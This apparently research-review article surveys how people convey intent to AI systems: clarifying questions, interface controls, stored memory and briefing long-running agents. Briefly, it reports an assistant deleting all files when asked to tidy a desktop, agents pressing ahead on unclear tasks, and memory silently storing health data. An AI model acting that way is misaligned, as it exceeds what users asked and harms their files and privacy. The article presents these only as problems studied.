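Users don't always welcome extra work of this kind. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested several deliberate obstacles, and all of them increased mental demand and effort compared with ordinary ChatGPT. Many raised the workload above that of writing without AI. Some participants put the extra effort into their text, while others felt it got in the way. One objected to having to "supply 100 words to get back 50 words".

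A stronger argument for the effort is that specifying helps people work out what they think. Someone who has to state a goal may discover that they haven't settled on one. In Shao and colleagues' data, friction was common and often productive in work such as debugging software and developing a brand's identity, where people often have to refine the goal along the way. But neither these data nor Onagh and Nayebi's experiment with explicit rules can show how much of the benefit came from that thinking and how much came from the extra information the model received.

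Deciding where the headline goes improves the catalogue, and the editor would have to do it even if she hired a photographer. Explaining for the fourth time that the table must be bare doesn't improve the catalogue, although both would count as effort on NASA-TLX. Users may be able to keep the useful effort while writing much less. In *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), people who answered questions by choosing between pictures reported about the same workload as people who wrote prompts, and one said the choices brought out details they "had not thought of".

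## When should the model ask, and when should it guess?

One question from the model could have saved the editor several attempts at the tablecloth. But if it had also asked about the juice, the curtains and the children's ages, the questions might have annoyed her more than the cloth did. The tests with incomplete requests showed that models rarely ask about missing details. Whether they should ask more depends on which questions they would ask and how much harm a wrong guess would do.

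### What a question is worth

A question is useful if the answer could lead to a better output. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, use a standard formula from decision theory for the value of asking:

$$V(a \mid h) = \mathbb{E}_{o}\left[\max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid h, a, o]\right] - \max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid h].$$

Here *h* is the conversation so far, *a* is the question, *o* is the user's answer, and *U*(*y*) is the utility of an output *y* to the user. The first term is the expected utility of the best output once the model has the answer, averaged over the answers the user might give. The second is the expected utility of the best output if the model doesn't ask. The model should ask when the difference is larger than the burden the question puts on the user.

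Suppose a request has two possible readings, with probabilities of 70% and 30%. An output has a utility of 1 if it follows the right reading and 0.2 if it follows the wrong one. Guessing the more likely reading gives an expected utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76. Asking a question that reveals the right reading raises this to 1, a gain of 0.24 before subtracting the user's effort in replying. The model should therefore ask if that effort lowers utility by 0.05, but guess if it lowers utility by 0.3.

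The table shows how the value of the question changes with the situation.

| Situation | Utility of the best guess | Value of a question that settles the matter |
|---|---|---|
| 70% and 30%, wrong output worth 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| 95% and 5%, wrong output worth 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| 70% and 30%, but the user can easily correct a mistake, so a wrong output is worth 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 70% and 30%, but one output worth 0.9 suits both readings | 0.90 | 0.10 |
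| 95% and 5%, but a wrong output does serious damage, worth −10 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

Requests for quick pictures are often in the third situation, and an agent that can delete files may be in the last one. The values fit Terry and colleagues' advice to act first only when a mistake does little harm.

The value of a question also depends on what the output is for. M R and colleagues give the example of a picture of a family at breakfast. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, asking about the table is probably more useful than asking about the food. Some questions are useful mainly because they lead to better ones. "What is the picture for?" doesn't settle any detail of the scene, but the answer would lead the model to ask about a headline.

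In practice, the model has to estimate the probabilities and utilities. If it gives the first reading a probability of 99% when the true figure is 70%, the question will seem worth 0.008 and the model won't ask it. This is a serious problem because models often follow the same wrong reading on every attempt.

### Training a model to ask about missing details

M R and colleagues trained a small open-weight model, Qwen3-8B, to ask better questions about pictures. They removed some information from 479 very detailed descriptions of photographs to create requests with missing details that they could check.

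First, a language model split each description into single details and wrote a yes-or-no check for each, such as "Is the car red?" The researchers then hid between 1 and 15 details, choosing important ones more often, and had a model rewrite the rest as an ordinary request. Another model played the user. It had the full description and answered the assistant's questions, but was instructed not to volunteer anything.

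When the questions ended, the assistant wrote a full description of the picture. Its reward was the share of hidden details that a judge model found in that description, so four out of six scored 0.67.

The assistant made 32 attempts at each request, and training reinforced the attempts that scored above the average for that request. If a detail is easy to guess, most attempts will include it, so including it won't raise a score much above the average. The method therefore mainly rewards questions that reveal something the assistant could not have guessed.

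The researchers tested the result on 78 new descriptions, with a simulated user that answered every question. The table gives the share of hidden details that the assistant recovered.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 14.8% | 13.6% |
| One question per hidden detail | 27.7% | 78.2% |

The improvement came from the questions, since the trained assistant was no better at guessing. Before training, its questions helped much less because they were often about the wrong things.

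The assistant was less good at deciding when to stop asking questions. When it could choose how many to ask, it tended to stop too early and recovered fewer details. This is unsurprising, since it always had a fixed number of questions during training. M R and colleagues also trained a version with simulated users who might stop answering at any point, hoping it would learn to ask the most valuable questions first. This version did no better than the original with impatient users.

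### Does it work with real people?

M R and colleagues then tested the assistant with 76 people in 456 sessions. In each session, a participant saw a photograph and wrote a prompt to reproduce it. The assistant asked questions one at a time until the participant stopped or had answered 15, and the system then made one picture. Each participant used the trained assistant in three sessions and the untrained one in three.

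| Average per session | Untrained assistant | Trained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Time | 8.9 minutes | 7.3 minutes |
| Words in the questions and answers | 194.5 | 266.8 |
| Gain in the picture's similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

With the trained assistant, people answered fewer questions, finished sooner and got pictures closer to what they intended. But each exchange was longer, about 95 words per answered question compared with 40. The trained assistant asked fewer yes-or-no questions, so people had more to explain in each reply.

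M R and colleagues suspect that people stopped earlier because they had already given the important information. But people may instead have stopped because the longer questions were more tiring, and the study did not measure how demanding the work felt. The gain in similarity is also small on a scale with a maximum of 1, and the study doesn't show whether people would notice it or be more satisfied.

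Participants could look at the photograph throughout, but their first prompts, with a median length of 74 words, still left out details that mattered. This is good evidence that questions can help people who know exactly what they want, but weaker evidence that they help people who are still deciding. The study also compared the trained model only with the same small model before training, and a larger model might ask good questions without this training.

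The assistant asked a question at every turn in these sessions, so the study tested which questions to ask but not when guessing would have been better.

### Choosing between pictures

Writing a long answer can be as hard as writing a prompt. The system in *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* lets people answer its questions by choosing a picture. In one example, a woman asks for "an app icon for hiking". The system asks what the main element should be and shows her pictures of mountains, backpacks, boots and trails. It adds her choice to a list of requirements that she can edit, then turns the list into a prompt.

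To choose its next question, the system uses a language model to estimate which answers the user might give. It scores a question about feature *v* as

$$\alpha_v \times \left(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\right),$$

where *p_i* is the probability of each answer and α_*v* is the feature's importance to the result. The part in brackets is the *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose the editor would want a bare table with a probability of 70% and a cloth with 30%. The entropy is 0.88 bits, and with an importance of 1 the score is 0.88. Four equally likely drinks have an entropy of 2 bits, but with an importance of 0.1 the score is only 0.2. The system would therefore ask about the cloth first. The score doesn't include the user's effort, so it ranks the questions but can't show when to stop asking them.

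In the user study, 128 people had up to 15 minutes to make a picture of their choice, such as a logo, a poster or a room. Half used the system, and the other half wrote and revised their own prompts. Both groups then rated how well the system had supported them on four scales, three of which covered the capability, instruction and intentionality gaps that make up the gulf of envisioning.

People who answered visual questions gave higher ratings on all four scales, with an average total of 21.84 out of 28 compared with 18.23. They also generated fewer pictures before they were satisfied (4.88 compared with 8.06), not counting the small pictures that illustrated the questions.

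The workload ratings did not differ significantly, so a large extra burden is unlikely, but a study with 64 people in each group could have missed a small one.

Visual questions may help inexperienced users most. Among people who wrote their own prompts, those who used image models at least weekly gave an average total rating of 19.73, compared with 17.56 for the rest. With the questions, the two groups gave almost identical ratings. However, the study was too small to establish that the benefit depends on experience.

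Asking the user questions seems to matter more than using the scoring formula to choose them. In a separate test with simulated users and professional design tasks, the researchers measured how similar the pictures were to the intended ones. The original prompts scored 0.471, and automatic rewriting raised this to 0.513. Visual questions raised it to 0.596 when a language model chose them without the formula, and to 0.613 with the formula. Most of the improvement therefore came from getting information that only the user had.

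### Why ordinary training may discourage questions

Developers commonly train chatbots on human preferences. People compare possible replies to a conversation, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this discourages models from asking questions, because people judge each reply before seeing how the conversation continues.

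Suppose seven out of ten people who ask a question about "football" mean soccer and three mean American football. If the model answers for soccer, seven people get a complete answer. If it asks which sport they mean, nobody gets an answer in the first reply. In a direct comparison, most people would probably choose the soccer answer, even though asking would let the model help all ten.

To address this, Zhang and colleagues judge the model's first reply after one more round. Simulated users with different interpretations of the request answer the clarifying question, and the model replies to each. Training then favours whichever first reply led to the right answer for the most users. If a direct answer does as well as a question, training prefers the direct answer, so that the model doesn't learn to ask unnecessary questions.

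The experiment used short factual questions and three small models. The score, out of 100, compares the models' answers with those that different users expected. Llama 3 scored about 25 when it always answered directly. When it always asked first, it scored 30.9 after training on judgments of single replies and 36.5 after training that looked one round ahead. The model always asked in both of these conditions, so the comparison shows that looking ahead led to better questions, not that ordinary training makes models ask less often.

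The simulated users may have made clarifying questions look more useful than they are. They knew the correct answer, and although the researchers rejected replies that contained it, a reply could still hint at it. Asking for clarification raised scores even on questions with only one reading.

Zhang and colleagues also trained models to choose between asking and answering. Llama 2's choices matched human judgments of which questions were ambiguous only 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices. A separate model trained to make this decision reached 59.0%, but the final answers were slightly worse. One reason may be that asking about an ambiguous request only takes up the user's time if the model can't use the reply.

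*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to longer conversations. For each possible reply, a simulated user continues the conversation for a few turns, and the reward depends on how it goes. The reward includes task success and a penalty for the amount of text, so a question has to justify the extra reading and writing. It also includes a judge model's rating of how interactive the conversation was, which could encourage questions that add little to the result.

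The researchers compared the trained model, based on the small Llama 3.1, with the same model without the extra training but instructed to ask questions. The instructions helped a little, but the model sometimes asked unnecessary questions. In mathematics, accuracy was 11.0% for the ordinary model, 12.5% with the instructions and up to 16.5% after training. The trained models also did better at writing documents and code, usually in shorter conversations.

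In a study with 201 people who wrote documents with an AI assistant, CollabLLM increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time spent by 10.4%. CollabLLM also offers suggestions, such as adding a personal story, so the study doesn't show that clarifying questions alone produced these gains.

*Curiosity by Design* (Darji and Lutellier, 2025) uses a separate classifier to decide whether a programming request is clear enough to answer, instead of having one model learn both skills.

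### What developers tell their models

Developers also publish rules for how their models should handle ambiguity. OpenAI's are in its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. The February 2025 version included the instruction "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", according to Mowshowitz in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. This was a guideline, the weakest kind of default in the document, and it did not specify when a question is appropriate.

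The October 2025 version was more specific about agents. OpenAI (2025) gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. To avoid such mistakes, the assistant should consider which of its actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask where appropriate. This fits the value-of-information rule. If the assistant would sort the files into the same folders under either reading of the request, it has no reason to ask. If one reading leads to deletion, even a small chance of error can justify a question.

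OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand people's intentions so that they can use good judgment when instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new section covers how models should use conversations and memories to work out what people want. If an earlier conversation shows that the editor sells tables, the model may not need to ask what the picture is for.

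*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the new advice on ambiguity. If possible, the model should cover the different readings in its response. It should check with users who might regret the request if they thought about it, and otherwise seek clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative. For the messy desktop, moving the files to a new folder would be safer than deleting them.

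The document also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", which limits how far a model should guess. It can point out that an angry email may be a mistake, but it shouldn't treat its prediction that the user will regret it as the user's decision not to send it.

Anthropic also publishes a constitution for its model Claude. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's reliance on principles and rules of action. The difference may matter less for clarifying questions than for other behaviour, because OpenAI's rules also leave much to the model's judgment. Under either approach, the model still has to estimate how likely it is that the editor wants a tablecloth.

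Such documents describe what developers want, which can differ from what their models do. OpenAI says its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026).

### When questions interrupt

One objection to clarifying questions is that people use AI to save time and don't want to answer a lot of questions, and the studies give this some support. In the study of visual questions, participants rated only 53% of the questions as useful, and some found the sequences too long or wanted to skip a question. In M R and colleagues' study, people answered a median of three questions per session, although they could have answered 15 and expected a bonus for good results.

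This is a good reason to ask fewer questions and put the most valuable ones first. Suppose four questions about the editor's picture would improve the result by 0.24, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01, and each places a burden of 0.03 on her. The model should ask the first three and guess the answer to the last. If each question annoys her more than the one before, with burdens of 0.03, 0.06 and 0.09, it should stop after two. Questions can be a much greater burden when the user has left an agent to work alone, because the work may have to wait until they return.

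Stating an assumption interrupts fewer users than asking a question. In the example with two readings, only the 30% of users for whom the guess was wrong would have to reply. This works well for quick pictures, but less well when the output takes an hour to make or check.

### When users don't know the answer

Another objection is that users may not be able to answer, and a wrong or uncertain answer can greatly reduce the value of a question. In the example with probabilities of 70% and 30%, suppose users pick the reading that would suit them in only 80% of cases. If the model follows their answers, its expected utility is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84, so the question is worth 0.08 instead of 0.24. If their answers are right only 70% of the time, the question is worth nothing, because the model would do equally well by always guessing the more likely reading.

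Sometimes a user can't answer a question because of its wording. A user who wants to remove duplicates from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] may not understand a question about "retaining unique elements", but they can probably say whether they want [1, 2, 3, 4] or [1, 3, 4]. Visual questions work in the same way.

A question can also help someone form a preference. One participant in the study of visual questions said a question about lighting "made me realize I cared about that". If the model had asked the editor where the headline should go, she might have noticed before seeing the first picture that she needed an empty strip. The value-of-information formula leaves out this benefit because it assumes the user's preferences exist before the question.

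But the options a model offers may also influence what people decide they want. Users of the visual system chose "Other" in only 4.6% of their answers. The options may have covered nearly everything they wanted, or typing an alternative may have seemed like too much effort. Expert analysts often went along with the random preferences of an AI agent, so people choosing between attractive pictures may also go along with what they are shown. A "no preference" option would at least let the editor leave the drinks to the model instead of inventing a preference.

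## Can other interfaces or stored context replace long prompts?

A clarifying question usually covers one point, while a set of controls could show the editor several at once, such as the camera height, the light and the space for text. Stored context could include the fact that she sells tables, so she would not need to type it. Controls could shorten her prompt only if they cover the details she cares about, and stored context only if it fits this picture.

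### The argument against the text box

In *Prompting Considered Harmful*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM, Meredith Ringel Morris argues that developers should phase out prompting. Morris describes it as a tool for testing and debugging models that has become the standard interface for everyone else.

Morris distinguishes prompting from natural language. A prompt may read like conversation, but models rarely ask for clarification, and a synonym or comma that a person would ignore can change their output. Some image prompts look more like code, with phrases separated by double colons and numerical settings at the end. An empty text box also doesn't show new users what they could ask for, whereas menus and templates let them recognise an option instead of thinking of it themselves.

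Wording is probably less of a problem now that models have improved, since clumsy phrasing did very little harm in the test with medical exam questions. The point about the empty box doesn't depend on how well the model interprets prompts. The editor might well have asked for a headline strip if a menu had listed "space for text".

The usual reply is that text is the most flexible interface, and Morris concedes that true natural language is "extremely expressive". A menu contains only the options its designer thought of. Nielsen (2025), in *Prompt Augmentation*, notes that Google's Imagen seemed to limit each menu to four choices, which made the menus quick to use but restricted what people could express. A choice among four options supplies at most 2 bits, so five such menus could in principle supply the 10 bits the editor needed. But if the menus cover art style, colour, season, mood and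 film type, she can't use them to keep the cloth off the table, which she could do with one sentence of text.

Controls can also be as hard to predict as prompts. The speech generator ElevenLabs has a slider labelled "Stability", and Nielsen found only by trial and error that lowering it made the voice sound more excited. By contrast, most people will understand the reading-level slider in ChatGPT's editing tool, which runs from kindergarten to graduate school.

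### Controls made for the request

In *Dynamic Prompt Middleware*, Drosos, Williams and colleagues (2025) had a language model create the controls, because designers can't foresee every request. They first surveyed 38 employees of a large software company, who wanted more control over AI explanations and wanted options that fit the task.

In the resulting system, the user types a short request, such as "Explain the formula" followed by a spreadsheet formula. One model proposes options for the level of detail, the focus and the learning goal, and selects an initial value for each. Another model writes the explanation and rewrites it whenever the user changes a selection. An option can add a longer instruction to the prompt than its label shows, so a click can replace a sentence the user would otherwise have to write.

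Sixteen people tried these generated controls and a fixed set of general ones, doing three tasks with each. The tasks included explaining a formula or some code and summarising a text, and participants had up to seven minutes for each task. They rated the generated controls more effective for steering the output (p = 0.02). Their median rating of the need for more control was 3 out of 7 with the generated controls and 5 with the fixed ones. Most preferred the generated controls, although they found them slightly more work. One participant said that in ordinary prompting it was hard to "even have the words for the context".

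The generated controls did not make it significantly easier to predict what an option would do. For explaining Python code, the fixed controls seem to have worked better. Drosos and colleagues did not compare the controls with ordinary chat, because their survey had already shown that people wanted more control. That preference isn't evidence that these controls work better than typing, so the study supports only the claim that people prefer tailored options to general ones.

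### Showing how the model read the request

Park, Lee and colleagues (*Bridging Gulfs in UI Generation through Semantic Guidance*, 2026) tried to show people who generate app and website screens how the model interprets their prompts. They analysed 907 pieces of prompting advice and example prompts from six commercial services, and sorted what users specify into four levels: the product, its visual style, the purpose of each screen, and individual parts such as buttons.

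Their system turns these levels into a form. Users can fill in the fields or type a description for GPT-5 to sort into them, and they can leave any field empty. After another model generates the screen, GPT-5 examines it and adds to the form the choices that the user did not make. For a user who asked for a "playful and engaging" style, these might be gradient backgrounds, rounded corners and bold type. The system also flags conflicts, such as a request for a screen that is both minimalist and dense with information. When the user edits a field, the system sends the generator that change, the existing code and an instruction to preserve the rest.

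Fourteen designers, engineers and product managers used the form and a chat interface with the same generator. With each interface, they made one screen from detailed requirements and one from an open brief, and revised both at least three times.

| Average rating out of 7 | Chat | Editable form |
|---|---|---|
| Expressing intent | 4.64 | 5.93 |
| Understanding the output | 3.86 | 5.93 |
| Making changes easily | 3.71 | 6.00 |
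| Matching the goal | 4.86 | 5.64 |

All these differences were statistically significant, but the gain in matching the goal was the smallest of the ten that Park and colleagues measured. The form seems to have made the work easier to follow and control more than it improved the result. The study relied on participants' ratings and did not compare the quality of the screens.

Five participants complained that a small request in the chat had changed other parts of the design. One asked for a different top section and found that the buttons at the bottom had changed colour. The form reduced this problem but didn't remove it, because the model still regenerated the whole screen.

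Some participants felt that a long description "thinned out" when GPT-5 divided it into fields. GPT-5 can also misread the finished screen, so that the form describes choices the generator never made. The editor can see a default such as a tablecloth without a form, so this approach is probably most useful for code or long documents, where defaults are easy to miss.

### Pointing, sketching and giving examples

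Some details are easier to show than to describe, such as layout, which Pyae's participants rarely put into words. Morris suggests that sketching might be faster and more intuitive than text for making and editing pictures. The editor could draw a rectangle across the top of the frame to show both the position and size of the headline strip.

Direct manipulation can also work with text. Park and colleagues describe DirectGPT, which lets users act on objects on the screen and translates those actions into prompts. In their own study, four participants wanted to adjust the generated screen by hand and have the form update to match.

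A sketch can contain details that its author did not intend. If the editor draws a square table because a square is quicker to draw, the model may make the table square. She also still needs words for "oak" and for the kind of family she wants.

Users can choose or supply an example instead of finding the right term. Many image tools have galleries where a user can pick a style without knowing what photographers call it. Nielsen also describes a Midjourney feature that turns an uploaded picture into several possible prompts, which the user can edit. Misty, another system that Park and colleagues mention, lets developers combine properties from several examples.

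However, one example fits many rules. The user who wants to remove every repeated number can show that [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] should become [1, 3, 4]. This rules out keeping one copy of each number, but not sorting the result, because the remaining numbers were already in ascending order. A second example, in which [4, 2, 1, 2, 3] becomes [4, 1, 3], rules out sorting. Similarly, if the editor attaches one picture from last year's catalogue, the model may copy the kitchen and ignore the bare table. Two pictures with different kitchens but the same bare table would make her meaning clearer.

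### Saving what the user would otherwise repeat

One participant in Drosos and colleagues' study complained of repeating the same context in prompt after prompt. Stored context can avoid this. Users can write *custom instructions*, standing rules for every conversation. Many assistants also have a *memory*, which saves information from earlier conversations, and some software compiles a *profile*, a summary of the user's habits and preferences. All three supply some of the common ground that a colleague would already have, so the editor could say just once that she sells tables and that the product must stay visible.

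OpenAI's *Dreaming*, announced in June 2026, lets ChatGPT combine information from many conversations in the background. OpenAI says that the original memory relied on clear cues, such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July, and that saved entries tended to become wrong or irrelevant over time. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*, users can now read and update a summary of the information ChatGPT has about them, and see which information it used to personalise an answer. Komando (2026) warns in *How to see and delete what ChatGPT remembers about you* that the summary may not show everything.

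An assistant with a memory has to decide when a stored fact matters. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) gives the example of a user who likes Sichuan food. That preference is irrelevant when the user checks the weather but may be relevant when they order dinner. If the user is vegetarian, that should always affect the order. In experiments with simulated users, *Memory Makes the Difference* (2026) found that memories that clarified a request helped the model answer more accurately and account better for the user's constraints, while irrelevant memories led to off-topic answers.

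### When a profile helps and when it distorts

In *Beyond Recall*, Gulaya (2026) tested the *behavioural specification*, a profile of about 5,000 words on how a person tends to reason and react. Software wrote specifications for 14 historical figures, each from half of the person's autobiography. Claude Haiku 4.5 then predicted how the person would respond in situations from the other half, and judge models compared the predictions with the text and scored them from 1 to 5.

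For the nine people the model had the least prior knowledge of, the specification raised the average score by 0.68 points compared with no information. Giving the model the first half of the book raised it by 0.91, but that text was about 25 times as long on average. In a separate comparison, the correct specification raised the score by 0.35 points, while a deliberately mismatched one lowered it by 0.25. Another person's specification, chosen at random, still raised it by 0.15, so some of the benefit probably comes from patterns that many people share.

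The specification helped most when a question required interpretation. One question was how the Japanese writer Fukuzawa Yukichi felt about visiting friends whose households had a doubtful reputation. Given only the facts that a memory system retrieved, the model hedged and scored 2.0. Given the specification, which described a man who conformed outwardly but kept his own convictions, the model correctly predicted that he would visit without hesitation and scored 4.2.

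The specification made answers worse when the retrieved facts already contained the answer. Another question asked how Yung Wing, who wrote a memoir of his life in China and the United States, explained technical ideas to non-specialists. In the memoir, he does so "in plain words", with a list of workshop machines. With the facts alone, the model came close to this and scored 4.2. With the specification added, it wrote about his strategic role as a mediator and scored 1.8.

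Gains and losses of this kind can cancel out, so an average near zero can hide large effects on individual answers. For the memory system in both examples, adding the specification raised the score by at least one point on 57 of 546 questions and lowered it by at least one point on 53.

Gulaya developed the software that writes the specifications, and the study involved no living users. Predicting what someone would say also differs from producing what they want. But the same mistake could easily happen in ordinary use. A note that the editor likes warm family scenes would help with a vague request for a catalogue page, but it would get in the way if she asked for a plain technical drawing of the table.

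### Do people prefer personalised answers?

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested whether people prefer answers written with memories about them. The 87 participants collected questions they had asked ChatGPT, along with facts about themselves and recent events in their lives. For each question, the same model wrote one answer with nine retrieved memories and one without any, and participants chose the answer they would rather receive. The researchers also varied how strongly they told the model to use the memories.

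| Instruction to the model | Preferred memory | Preferred no memory | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they meaningfully improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memories where relevant and appropriate | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memories whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

These figures don't show how often memory helps in everyday use, because the researchers picked, from about 100 questions per person, the 15 for which memory changed the answer most. When memory does change an answer substantially, it seems about as likely to make the answer worse as better, and pushing the model to use memory more makes the results worse. The results also vary by model. Under the middle instruction, participants preferred memory more often than not with GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 5, but rejected it by 59.5% to 30.7% with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

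Automatic tests can hide this problem. Among pairs where participants clearly preferred one answer, they chose the one with memory 45.0% of the time, while GPT-5.2 as a judge chose it 67.2% of the time. A developer who relied on such a judge would probably build an assistant that brings up personal details more often than users like.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a five-day trial at Google DeepMind in which 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships. Depending on their group, the chatbot had summaries of earlier sessions, a profile based on a survey, or no personal information. People with either kind of stored context noticed that the answers were more personal, but did not find the chatbot more useful than people without it did. Ratings of usefulness rose over the week in all three groups. However, each day had a different assigned topic, so people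 had little to repeat even without memory. Memory might help more with a project that someone returns to every day.

### Outdated rules and private details

Stored context can go wrong without any visible sign. Illingworth (2026), in *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot*, describes telling a research tool to return only peer-reviewed work. Much of the most useful material in the field later appeared as preprints and company papers, and the tool left these out for months without showing an error message.

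Memories that the system collects on its own can be harder to correct. In *PAIR* (2026), a study of an AI companion, twelve participants said it had forgotten things, and six described confusion about time or context. It treated an event from three days earlier as current for one of the six, and treated another participant's occasional activities as regular habits. Nine participants said their corrections did not last or that they eventually stopped making them, which brings back the burden that memory is supposed to remove.

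Users also lose privacy, often without having asked for anything to be saved. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 ChatGPT memories from 80 people and detected a request to remember something in only 4% of cases. About 28% of the memories contained personal data as European law defines it, and 35% of the participants had health information in theirs. Most of the memories (84%) were directly based on what the person had said, so inaccuracy was not the main problem.

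Zaman and Hoque (2026) found a similar result in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*. Among 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, ChatGPT saved over 95% of memories without an explicit request. It also recorded passing symptoms as lasting traits. A user who mentions a few bad nights could end up with a record of insomnia, which is more sensitive and less accurate than what the user said. Both studies searched for phrases such as "remember this", so they may have missed indirect requests, and both used data from before the June 2026 change.

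### Who does the work, and who notices a mistake?

| | Who does the work | Can the user see the interpretation? | What happens when it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text prompt | The user | Usually only in the output | The user rewrites the prompt |
| Generated controls | The model proposes and the user chooses | The choices, but not their effects | The user picks another option, if there is a suitable one |
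| Editable form | The model fills in fields and the user checks them | Yes, if the analysis is accurate | The user edits a field, though other parts may change |
| Manipulation or sketch | The user shows what to do | Only in the output | The user adjusts it, or explains which details were accidental |
| Examples | The user finds or picks them | No, because the model may copy any feature | The user adds a contrasting example |
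| Custom instructions | The user, once | The rule, but not always its effect | The mistake recurs until the user remembers the rule |
| Memory or profile | The system | Partly | The mistake can recur, and corrections may not last |

Memory and profiles require the least work from the user, but mistakes in them are among the hardest to notice. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation about clarifying questions, that a right output is worth 1, an unnoticed wrong one is worth 0.2, and typing a preference each time lowers the value by 0.05. Typing then gives 0.95. If the system silently applies a stored preference that fits 90% of requests, the expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92, slightly worse than typing. With these numbers, silent use is better than typing only if the preference is wrong less than 6.25% of the time.

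If the system tells the user when it applies the preference, the user can easily correct a mistake, so a wrong output might be worth 0.9 and the expected value rises to 0.99. For the editor, a line such as "I left the table bare, as in your other catalogue pictures" would be enough. She could ignore it for the spring catalogue and ask for a cloth when she needs a picture of a Christmas dinner.

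## How does specifying change when an agent works alone for hours?

The editor loses about three minutes to a bad picture. If she asks an agent to lay out the whole catalogue overnight and it puts an unwanted cloth on every table, she won't find out until the next morning. Most people learn what to specify by rewording the prompt and trying again, which is impractical when each attempt takes hours.

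The delay makes even unlikely mistakes worth preventing. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the model gets a detail wrong and has to start again. Mentioning the detail saves an average of nine seconds for a three-minute picture, which is less than it takes to type a sentence. For a four-hour run, it saves 12 minutes. The editor can do other work while she waits, so she may count an hour's delay as only ten minutes of her own time, but mentioning the detail still saves her two minutes. The risk also grows with the number of details. If an agent has to settle 20 details and has a 95% chance of getting each one right, it gets all of them right in only 36% of runs.

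Most agent work is still much shorter than this. The median turn in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lasts around 45 seconds, according to Anthropic figures quoted by the newsletter Latent Space. When agents work for longer, users usually see the result only at the end, which *When Should Users Check?* (2025) describes as the dominant arrangement in current systems.

### Briefing a colleague and briefing an AI

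In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared how people brief an AI and a human colleague on the same long project. They recruited 16 software engineers, researchers and designers from their own institution, Google DeepMind. All had extensive experience with coding or research agents.

Each participant chose a complex project that would take a few months, such as designing a tool for script writers or planning a major home renovation. They then had 20 minutes to write each of two briefs for new team members, one a person and the other a competent AI that could write code, search the internet and write documents. The order of the briefs varied, and interviews followed.

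The briefs for the AI averaged 346 words and those for the human 175. Both usually covered the purpose, goals and milestones, but the human briefs left the route open. Petridis and colleagues compare them to a compass, and the AI briefs to railway tracks. Participants laid three kinds of track:

- Everyone prescribed the output in detail. One participant wanted a score from 0 to 100 for how novel a research idea was, with reasons.
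- Half told the AI where to look. The brief for the home renovation listed city departments and even social media posts.
- About half told the AI when to stop and report. One participant required approval of the search criteria before the AI began a literature review.

Participants gave several reasons for the difference. They expected an AI to follow the letter of an instruction and miss its purpose. One feared that an AI told to "use a database" would pick a powerful system that was hard to maintain, whereas a colleague would work out that the project needed something simple. They also expected the AI to "steamroll right ahead" when something was unclear, and the research agents given incomplete questions mostly did this.

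Trust in a colleague's knowledge mattered too. The participant planning the renovation said he would not hire someone who didn't know to go to the planning department. People also kept the human brief short partly out of politeness, since reading a long one would take up a colleague's time. They felt free to give an AI thousands of files, although Petridis and colleagues note that people who pay for their own computing may be less willing to do so.

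The study shows what experienced users believe an AI needs, but nobody carried out the projects, so it can't show whether the longer briefs would have worked better. Some of the tracks may be habits from older models. Participants didn't want to keep writing this way. They wanted an AI that would question a flawed plan and help them work out what they wanted, without the small talk a colleague expects.

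Petridis and colleagues suggest that an agent could first write a rough draft or do a small test run. For a literature review, it might go through every step with only a few papers. Before the agent spends hours on the full version, the user would find out if it can't open an important library or skips a step. The researchers have not tested these suggestions.

### Do coding agents notice that something is missing?

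If agents reliably noticed gaps and asked about them, users could write shorter briefs. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents do this, using 500 software problems that users had reported on GitHub. GPT-4o shortened each report to convey the general problem but not the details needed to fix it. For example, one shortened report said that a method failed with a certain kind of input but didn't name the method.

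Across three conditions, the agents received the full report, the short report alone, or the short report with a chance to question a simulated user who had the full one. Tests then checked whether the agent had fixed the problem.

Agents given the short report and no encouragement to ask questions almost never asked any. In a separate experiment, the researchers randomly gave each agent a full or a short report and told it, with varying emphasis, that it could ask questions. The correct decision was to ask about a short report and not about a full one, so guessing would be right half the time.

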